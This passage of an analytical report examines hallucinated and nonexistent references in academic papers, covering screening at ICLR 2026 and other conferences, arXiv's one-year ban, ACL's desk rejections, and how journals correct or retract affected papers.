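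all submissions = 0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.45

published papers = 0.853 × 1 = 0.853

ratio = 3.45 ÷ 0.853 ≈ 4.0.

Submissions would have four times as many nonexistent references as publications, even though the journal removed very few from the papers it accepted. For a ratio of ten, the rejected manuscripts would need nearly 12 times the rate of the accepted ones. This is possible, since journals also receive the output of paper mills, but other differences probably contribute:

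- Veracity's flags include wrong DOIs and missing authors, and copy-editors correct some of these before publication.
- Authors often send a rejected manuscript to another journal, so the same bad reference can turn up in several journals' submissions.
- The pilot submissions may be more recent than the publications, and the problem has been growing.

So the two findings are compatible. Publishers probably keep many nonexistent references out of their journals, but mostly by rejecting whole manuscripts, often for reasons unrelated to the references. Rejection protects the journal better than the literature, because another journal may publish the manuscript with the same references.

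A publisher could settle the question with files it already has. It would run the same checker, with the same settings, on the submitted, revised and published versions of every manuscript a journal received in a given month, and confirm the flags by hand. Comparing versions of the accepted papers would show what reviewing and editing remove. Comparing accepted and rejected manuscripts at submission would show the effect of selection, and the editors' recorded reasons would show how often the references themselves led to rejection. It would also help to know how many rejected manuscripts later appeared elsewhere.

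Outsiders can rarely do this. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) calls for making review materials public, including rejected papers. The study, by the developers of HalluCiteChecker, found nearly 300 affected papers at ACL's conferences.

### Screening at ICLR 2026

ICLR comes closer to this kind of openness than most journals, because anyone can read its submissions and their ratings on the website OpenReview. In November 2025, its chairs announced in *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews* (ICLR, 2025) that they would reject papers with extensive, undisclosed LLM use. They said that careless LLM use often leads to hallucinated references.

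GPTZero scanned 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues report that 50 of them contained at least one hallucinated reference. Each of the 50 already had three to five reviews. If the 300 were a random sample, more than 3,000 submissions would have been affected. The company expected to find only hundreds, so the sample was presumably not random.

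Two of these papers had an average rating of 8 out of 10 and would almost certainly have been accepted, as Esau and colleagues stress. Two more averaged 6, and nearly all the rest averaged 4.5 or less. Most of the reviewers had missed the fake references but disliked the papers anyway, which is the selection effect from the calculation above.

The company published one example from each paper, and in three of the four best-rated papers the example is a corrupted reference to a real work. One of these references gives the correct title, "Segment everything everywhere all at once", but lists ten wrong authors. A reviewer who knows that paper would recognise the title and have little reason to check the rest of the reference.

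The conference went on to check its submissions as a whole:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Submissions | 19,525 |
| References that GPTZero checked | More than 700,000 |
| References flagged for manual checking | 9,000 |
| Manuscripts with flagged references | Around 1,000 |
| Submissions rejected without a full decision, for any violation | 779 |

GPTZero flagged about 1.3% of the references, and about 5% of the manuscripts were affected. That makes nine flags per affected manuscript, which is surprisingly many, given that Xu and colleagues found that nearly nine out of ten affected conference papers had only one invalid reference. The 1.3% figure comes from GPTZero and the 5% figure from the chairs, who may have counted manuscripts after someone had cleared some of the flags.

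After the manual checks, the programme chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let authors appeal. They declined to tell Naddaf and Quill how many papers this affected, but it was at most 779, or 4% of submissions, which is ICLR's total for all violations. At least about 200 of the flagged manuscripts must therefore not have been rejected on these grounds, either because the chairs cleared them or because their authors withdrew them first.

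Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR has hired GPTZero to check future submissions during peer review. Other computer science conferences have also begun to screen submissions instead of relying on reviewers. Stringhini and Blackburn used Hallucinator as chairs of ICWSM and of ACSAC, a computer security conference, and they also pass on the figures from USENIX Security:

| Conference | Submissions | With references to nonexistent works | Share |
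|---|---|---|---|
| ACSAC 2025 | 408 | 8 | 2.0% |
| ICWSM 2026, January round | 298 | 11 | 3.7% |
| USENIX Security 2026, first round | 1,181 | 21 | 1.8% |

These rates are roughly two to four times the 1.1% that GPTZero confirmed among accepted NeurIPS papers. The comparison is loose because the fields and tools differ, but it fits a ratio of four better than a ratio of ten. Two other leading security conferences, IEEE S&P and ACM CCS, have also started to reject such papers without review. CHI and CSCW, which cover how people use computers, have adopted similar policies.

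### When to run the check

| Stage | What the check adds | What it misses | Who follows up the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | Finds faults before reviewers spend time on the manuscript | References that authors add or change later | Editorial staff, or a conference's chairs |
| During revision | Finds references that authors add in response to reviewers | Changes during copy-editing | The editor handling the manuscript |
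| Before publication | Covers the list that readers will see | Nothing that the earlier checks would find, but it comes too late to spare the reviewers | Production staff, or a conference's chairs |

A check before review requires the most manual work, because it includes manuscripts that the journal will later reject. ICLR accepted 27% of its submissions, so if the flags had been spread evenly, checking only the accepted papers would have left people with about 2,500 flagged references to examine instead of 9,000. But an early check can save reviewers' time. ICLR lost much of this benefit for the 50 papers in GPTZero's first scan, because reviewers had already assessed them.

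Fake references can enter a paper during revision. Reviewers often ask for more citations, and an author in a hurry may get them from a chatbot. In Stringhini and Blackburn's experience, chatbots are most likely to invent a reference when asked an overly narrow question about a study that may not exist. A reviewer's request can easily lead to such a question. They also warn that a review written by AI may mention nonexistent research, and a conscientious author could then add a fake reference because the reviewer asked for it.

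Only the check before publication covers every earlier change. ACL also mentions that, at conferences with anonymous review, accepted papers no longer have to stay anonymous, so the organisers can put them through an automated system more freely. But by this stage the reviewers have done their work and the authors expect to publish, so a confirmed fake reference is much more disruptive than at submission.

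Most journals would probably do best to run a full check at submission and a second one just before publication. The second check takes little extra work if the software compares the two reference lists and searches only for new or changed references. An editor who wants to find problems before the final check can run the same comparison on each revision.

Xu and colleagues recommend giving reviewers a short summary of a manuscript's doubtful references. The survey suggests that reviewers won't look for nonexistent references unless an editor points them out. A reviewer who learns that nobody can find reference 17 can judge whether the argument depends on it, which is a better use of an expert than searching for 40 titles. Sabine Kleinert of *The Lancet* told 林 that the limits of current tools make careful editorial checks and rigorous peer review more important.

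### What the reference list indicates about the rest of the paper

Chris Graf of Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that nonexistent references usually reflect broader problems with the content. The arXiv data partly support him, because rejected manuscripts had 4.5 times the rate of nonexistent references found in accepted ones. Part of this difference may be circular. If the moderators' automated tools respond to signs of AI writing, they will select manuscripts with hallucinated references whether or not the research is bad. And nearly four fifths of the nonexistent references were in manuscripts the moderators accepted.

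Yin and colleagues also found that the growth came mainly from papers with at most a tenth of their references unmatched. Papers with half or more unmatched, as one might expect of a wholly fabricated article, increased far less. On arXiv, senior authors with affected papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors with comparable papers, so inexperience may be as common a cause as dishonesty.

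After GPTZero's findings, the NeurIPS board said that the content of the affected papers was "not necessarily invalidated". *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, objects that a hallucinated reference is as serious as a hallucinated experimental result, since authors cite earlier work to support their claims. The board is right that a proof or an experiment can be sound even if a reference in the introduction is fake. But the fake reference was there to support a claim, and Stringhini and Blackburn point out that if the authors only replace the reference, the AI-generated claim stays in the paper. The evidence justifies a closer look at the whole manuscript, starting with the sentences that cite the missing works, but it doesn't support Stringhini and Blackburn's conclusion that nothing in such a paper can be trusted.

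The opposite inference, from a clean list to sound science, is much weaker. Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 manuscripts have serious flaws, and that 4.5% of these but only 1% of the others cite a nonexistent work. (These numbers are invented, apart from the ratio of 4.5, which on arXiv applies to references rather than manuscripts.)

| | Seriously flawed | Sound | Share that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
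| At least one nonexistent reference | 135 | 70 | 66% |
| Clean list | 2,865 | 6,930 | 29% |
| All manuscripts | 3,000 | 7,000 | 30% |

Finding a nonexistent reference in a manuscript raises the probability that it has serious flaws from 30% to 66%. Finding none lowers that probability by less than one percentage point, because almost all manuscripts, including almost all those with serious flaws, have no nonexistent references.

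A reference list with no fakes will probably mean even less in future, because authors can run the open checkers themselves, and so can an AI system that writes a whole paper. Stringhini and Blackburn asked two AI agents to write a survey article and then to correct any nonexistent references. Claude Opus 4.5 invented three of its 53 references and fixed two of them. Codex 5.3 had six fakes among 50 references and still had six after its corrections, because it had fixed one and introduced another. Both models are now old, and Queen and Zou found that newer ones rarely invent references. *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, a post on the website of computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis, argues that once an impressive bibliography takes almost no work to produce, its size and breadth are no longer credible evidence that the authors put in effort or understood the subject.

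## What editors do once a nonexistent reference is found

An editor who finds a nonexistent reference in a submission can privately reject the manuscript or ask the authors to fix it. If the paper has already been published, the journal has to respond publicly, with a correction or a retraction. While it investigates, it can also publish an expression of concern, which warns readers of possible problems.

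### Submissions

Publishers described their policies on submissions to Naddaf and Quill, and Taylor & Francis gave Retraction Watch more detail in May 2026.

| Publisher or journal | Response to a nonexistent reference in a submission |
|---|---|
| Springer Nature | Withdraws the submission |
| Sage | May reject it, or ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions or suggest wider misconduct |
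| Taylor & Francis | The same, but usually rejects it if problematic references are more than a small proportion of the list or seriously damage the manuscript's integrity |
| Taylor & Francis: *Review of International Political Economy* (*RIPE*) | Bars the authors from resubmitting the work |
| Wiley | May ask the author to clarify "minor issues" |

Wiley didn't say what it does about a nonexistent reference, because the "minor issue" in its answer could be a wrong page number. A single invented reference in the introduction would end a submission at Springer Nature, but might lead only to a revision at Sage or most Taylor & Francis journals. Under Alison Johnston's rule, *RIPE* would have rejected about 25 manuscripts in January 2026 alone. Their authors can still submit them to other journals, whose editors have no way of knowing about the rejection.

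Taylor & Francis's "small proportion" is a questionable measure of carelessness. Two invented references make up 10% of a list of 20 but only 2% of a list of 100, and whoever compiled the longer list was no more careful.

A revision is the fairest outcome for an author who made an honest mistake. But a new reference doesn't fix a claim that a chatbot made up, so the editor should also ask the author to justify the claim or delete it.

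### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors as well as their papers. According to the news site 404 Media, he wrote that authors would get a one-year ban if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they hadn't checked what an LLM had produced. His examples were hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. After the ban, arXiv would take an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference had accepted them.

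Tay points out that Dietterich announced this on X and not on a formal policy page, though he also explained it in an interview with *Nature*. The terms have since become milder. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year is up. They will have to submit peer-reviewed work only "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically only for their next three submissions. Sigurðsson also described the ban as a way to enforce existing standards, not as a new rule.

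Dietterich called the year-long ban a "one-strike" policy, but Analytics Insight notes that moderators have to act before it applies. Authors can also appeal. Some scholars still find a year too harsh for a first offence, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Anna Abalkina, who studies research integrity at the Free University of Berlin, welcomes the ban as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills. But Yin and colleagues found that nonexistent references are especially common among early-career authors, so many of those banned will probably be inexperienced rather than fraudulent.

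Reese Richardson, a research-integrity specialist at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the policy. Pursuing every case would require its staff to judge thousands of manuscripts a year and answer the appeals, while pursuing only a few would give authors little reason to fear the policy. The yearly number may be even higher, since Yin and colleagues estimated 3,353 hallucinated references on arXiv in August 2025. At the *Lancet* audit's average of 1.4 per affected paper, that is about 2,300 papers in one month. But even a small risk of a ban could deter authors from submitting unchecked references, since they can run a list through a free checker in minutes.

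A nonexistent reference isn't always evidence of AI use. The nonexistent article "Education Governance and Datafication" has had an entry in Google Scholar, and an author who copied the reference from there would be careless but might not have used a chatbot. A leftover chatbot remark is much better evidence. Moderators would do well to look for that kind of evidence, or for several invented references, before they call a case incontrovertible.

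arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, provided that they agreed to be authors. For collaborations with thousands of members, which are common in particle physics, it makes an exception. It lets the collaboration find and punish whoever posted the paper without clearance, although arXiv may suspend that person too. The exception is sensible, but it leaves small teams worse off. A statistician who analysed the data for a paper with four other authors may have had no more to do with the reference list than a physicist in a team of 3,000.

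### Accepted papers at ACL 2026

The organisers of ACL 2026, a conference on language processing, rejected more than 100 papers they had already accepted, because the final versions failed a check. They called these "desk rejections", although that term usually means rejection without review and these papers had passed review. The programme chairs expressed regret and acknowledged that some authors might already have booked travel.

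ACL's rule covers nonexistent references "whether human-authored or LLM-generated", so the chairs only had to show that the cited work doesn't exist, whereas arXiv also has to establish where the reference came from. This makes ACL's rule easier to apply consistently. The same penalty applies whether an author invented a source or used software that generated it, and the chairs call the two "equally unacceptable".

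The chairs and ACL's executive decided that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process, according to an update to the statement. The authors lose their place at the conference, but they can try again. Reviewers will also have to assess more than 100 papers that their colleagues had already found good enough. Letting the authors correct their references before publication would have spared reviewers this work, but it would also have taught authors that a fake reference has no consequences if somebody finds it in time.

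### Published papers

In one simple case, Guillaume Cabanac reported on PubPeer in January 2026 that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* contained a false citation of his work, and in March the journal changed the reference to point to his preprint. The paper was about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices. Brett Duane told Naddaf and Quill that the authors had independently checked the references ChatGPT suggested, and that the false one they missed did not affect the conclusions.

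The faulty reference was easier to correct because the preprint it was meant to cite existed. When the cited work doesn't exist, the journal has no correct reference to substitute. The authors have to find another source for the claim or remove the claim, and the journal has to decide whether the paper can do without it.

In May 2026, the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education*, Anastasia Christou and Steve Lambert, and their deputy, Rosalind Latiner Raby, published an editorial in the journal about attacks on academic freedom. At least nine of the editorial's 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors, according to an extract in Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026) reported that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, was investigating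 by September.

Taylor & Francis asked the three for details to verify the references, but their answers didn't resolve its concerns. It retracted the editorial on 12 November, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026). But the dental authors could say where their faulty reference came from. Chris Graf of Springer Nature describes a similar test, under which a published paper gets a correction if the authors can document how the error arose and show that the rest of the paper is reliable.

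Other cases have moved faster, slower or not at all:

| Publication | Faulty references | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *International Dental Journal* article | One, to a real preprint | Corrected about two months after the report |
| *Journal of Further and Higher Education* editorial | At least 9 of 31 | Retracted six months after publication |
| *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* article on bowel surgery | 12 of 14 | Retracted |
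| Springer Nature book on machine learning | 25 of 46 that the publisher couldn't verify | Retracted |
| *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* article | At least five | Unchanged a year after publication |
| Chapter in a 2024 Wiley book on biodiversity | At least eight | Under investigation in September 2026 |

In November 2025, Springer Nature's journal *DARU* published an article that criticised PubPeer as open to misuse. PubPeer's users soon found five references in it that don't seem to exist, and another that credited Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, with a *Nature* article he never wrote. Springer Nature withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, so it would have rejected this article at submission, but it left the published version unchanged for a year. Retraction Watch, which reported this in *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article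 with fake reference* (2026), has an obvious interest in the case, but anyone can check whether the article has changed.

An ecologist found the faults in the Wiley chapter when she tried to look up a 2020 study on rewilding. She told the publisher on 7 September and got only an automated reply, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley investigating book chapter on biodiversity for fake references* (2026). A spokesperson later said that Wiley investigates all concerns. The article appeared only 16 days after her report, so it is too early to say that Wiley failed to act. The ecologist asked to stay anonymous for fear of retaliation from the chapter's authors, and other readers may keep quiet for the same reason.

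### The papers that nobody has corrected

These cases all came to a journalist's attention, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. The *Lancet* audit is a better guide. In February 2026 Topaz and colleagues looked up the 2,810 affected papers in the Retraction Watch Database, which records retractions and other notices, and in other sources. They found no publisher action on 98.4% of them, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Publishers had acted on only about 45 papers, or possibly slightly more if the sources missed some minor corrections.

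"Most people assume someone is checking," Topaz told ThePrint, an Indian news site. The figure supports his point, but it doesn't show that publishers ignore complaints. Probably nobody had complained about most of the papers, because nobody had noticed the fake references before the audit. Some of the papers had appeared only weeks earlier, and even the quick correction in the dental journal took about two months. To learn how publishers respond, someone would have to send them the list and count again later.

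Nobody seems to have published such a count. All five publishers in *Nature*'s analysis said in the spring that they intended to investigate the papers it flagged, and Taylor & Francis said it was already looking into some of them. None appears to have announced results. The neuroscientist Michał Wójcik has reported on PubPeer more than 500 papers with broken or mismatched DOIs. Those papers would also be a good sample to follow up.

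Topaz and colleagues want publishers to screen papers they have already published. They also recommend that databases of retractions and corrections add a category for fabricated references, which would show how many cases end in a correction, a retraction or no action.

### Should journals retract every affected paper?

In a commentary published with the *Lancet* audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of the medical journals *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue that people who agree to be authors take responsibility for everything in the paper. They add that retractions might make other authors check their references more carefully.

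David Resnik told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on how much the reference contributes to the study's results. Topaz agrees. He would retract a paper if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions, but thinks a correction is more proportionate if one or two are incidental. He says many of these are probably honest mistakes by authors who didn't check what an AI tool gave them. Only about 250 of the 2,810 papers in his audit had three or more fabricated references.

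The number of fake references in a paper is only a rough guide to how much they matter. Five in an introduction may do less damage than one invented trial in a review that pools the results of ten. Someone has to read the paper to judge the damage, and the authors have an incentive to call a fake reference incidental. Bauchner and Rivara's rule avoids these arguments, which helps an editor with dozens of cases.

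Several readers who commented on the Retraction Watch article also want every affected paper retracted. One, a manuscript reviewer, argues that a fabricated reference proves the authors neither read the cited works nor wrote the paper. It doesn't prove this, because a chatbot can corrupt a genuine reference list while formatting it. Another reader asked whether journals should then also retract papers that misrepresent real sources or leave out inconvenient ones.

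At the error rate Baethge and Jergas found, more than 99% of medical papers with 40 references contain at least one serious misquotation, if errors are independent. A journal that retracted every paper with a claim its sources don't support would have to retract almost all of its papers. So the case for retracting a paper over one incidental fake reference has to rest on what the reference reveals about the authors, or on deterrence, rather than on harm to readers.

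Deterrence is a better reason to reject submissions than to retract papers. A rejection mainly hurts the authors, who can fix the manuscript and try again. A retraction also takes sound results away from everyone who relies on them. If *Nature*'s estimate is right, Bauchner and Rivara's rule would require more than 110,000 retractions for 2025 alone. Resnik and Topaz's rule is better for published papers, but journals should require authors to show that the paper holds up without the fake reference.

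Every case seems to need at least some response from the journal. Mohammad Hosseini says that a journal must publish a correction even if the fake reference doesn't affect the findings and the authors disclosed their use of AI. Cabanac, who compares a paper with hallucinated references to "a plane flying with inexistent bolts", wants a prompt expression of concern, followed by a decision on whether to correct or retract. A prompt expression of concern seems excessive for one faulty reference that the authors can explain within a week, but it would have suited the *DARU* article, whose readers went a year without a warning.

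### Misconduct and intent

Retracting a paper is separate from finding that a person committed misconduct. Resnik and Hosseini would count nonexistent references as misconduct when they serve as data, as in a literature review or a statistical study of publications. Renee Hoch of PLOS told Retraction Watch that the definition of misconduct includes intent, and that the institution, not the journal or publisher, should decide whether a case meets that definition.

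The two positions concern different things, damage to the data and intent to deceive. An author who lets a chatbot add an invented trial to a review has corrupted the data, perhaps unintentionally, while one who knowingly makes up a source for a passing remark has intended to deceive but hasn't touched any data. A reader on Retraction Watch suggested a middle position, that failing to check one's references "borders on reckless behavior". This seems right for someone who pastes in a chatbot's list without reading it, but less so for someone whose translation program changed correct references.

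Journals can't easily tell these authors apart because they see only the manuscript and what the authors choose to tell them, while a university can ask for drafts and interview the co-authors separately. The *Lancet* audit couldn't determine the cause either, as Practical Neurology notes, so its 2,810 papers don't show how common misconduct is.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, updated its retraction guidelines in 2025. Under these guidelines, journals should retract a paper when they find any form of misrepresentation, including undisclosed use of AI, according to Library Learning Space (2025). An editor could therefore retract a paper with hallucinated references because the authors hid their use of a chatbot. But journals differ in which uses authors must disclose, and a paper can contain the same fake references even if its authors disclosed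 using a chatbot.

The update also covers citation manipulation, such as citing papers to inflate someone's citation count. IOP Publishing writes in an article for the publishers' association ALPSP that it rarely sees direct evidence of intent in these cases, only suspicious patterns. The guidance on manipulation doesn't fit nonexistent references well, since a work that doesn't exist usually has no author who would gain from the citation.

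COPE held a forum on doubtful citations on 22 June 2026. AcademicJobs' *Understanding the COPE Forum and Its Focus on Citation Practices* reports that participants discussed when such citations warrant a correction, an expression of concern or a retraction, but it mentions no agreed answer. Editors still seem to have no common rule for handling a paper with one nonexistent reference.

### What authors are owed

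The heavier the penalty, the more certain an editor needs to be. A checker's flag is never enough, because so many flags are false. Someone has to confirm it by hand, as ACL's chairs did, and even that needs a further safeguard because the person checking can also be wrong. If the people who followed up Hallucinator's 3,924 false alarms in the earlier example wrongly upheld 1% of them, they would judge 39 genuine references to be faulty, in addition to the 44 that are.

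Most of those 39 authors could clear themselves if the journal asked. In a fair request, the journal names the reference, explains where it searched, and gives the authors enough time to produce the source or explain the error. Taylor & Francis questioned the academic-freedom editorial's authors before retracting it. ICLR let authors appeal only after it had rejected their papers, which is late but better than no appeal. ACL's statement doesn't mention a chance to reply beforehand or an appeal, so an author with a real but obscure source may have had to go through review again to prove it exists.

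Editors will also have cases they can't decide, as *Nature*'s journalists did. If the authors can't produce the work and the editor can't show that it doesn't exist, it seems reasonable to ask them to remove the reference and the claim it supports, but not to ban them. The person who decides should be independent of the authors, which in the case of the editorial meant the publisher had to take over from the journal's editors.

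False citations also affect the people named in them, because readers may believe they made claims that they never made. Cabanac learned of his from an automatic Google Scholar notification. Sarah S. Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard University, learned of hers from the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly*, who emailed her on 31 March 2026 to apologise and say that the journal had retracted an article that falsely cited her and five other scholars. In Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026), Richardson praised the editor's care but said she suspects that most hallucinated citations are never discovered. The journal needed to contact only six people, so other journals could easily do the same. The scholars could then ask databases to remove any entries for works they didn't write.
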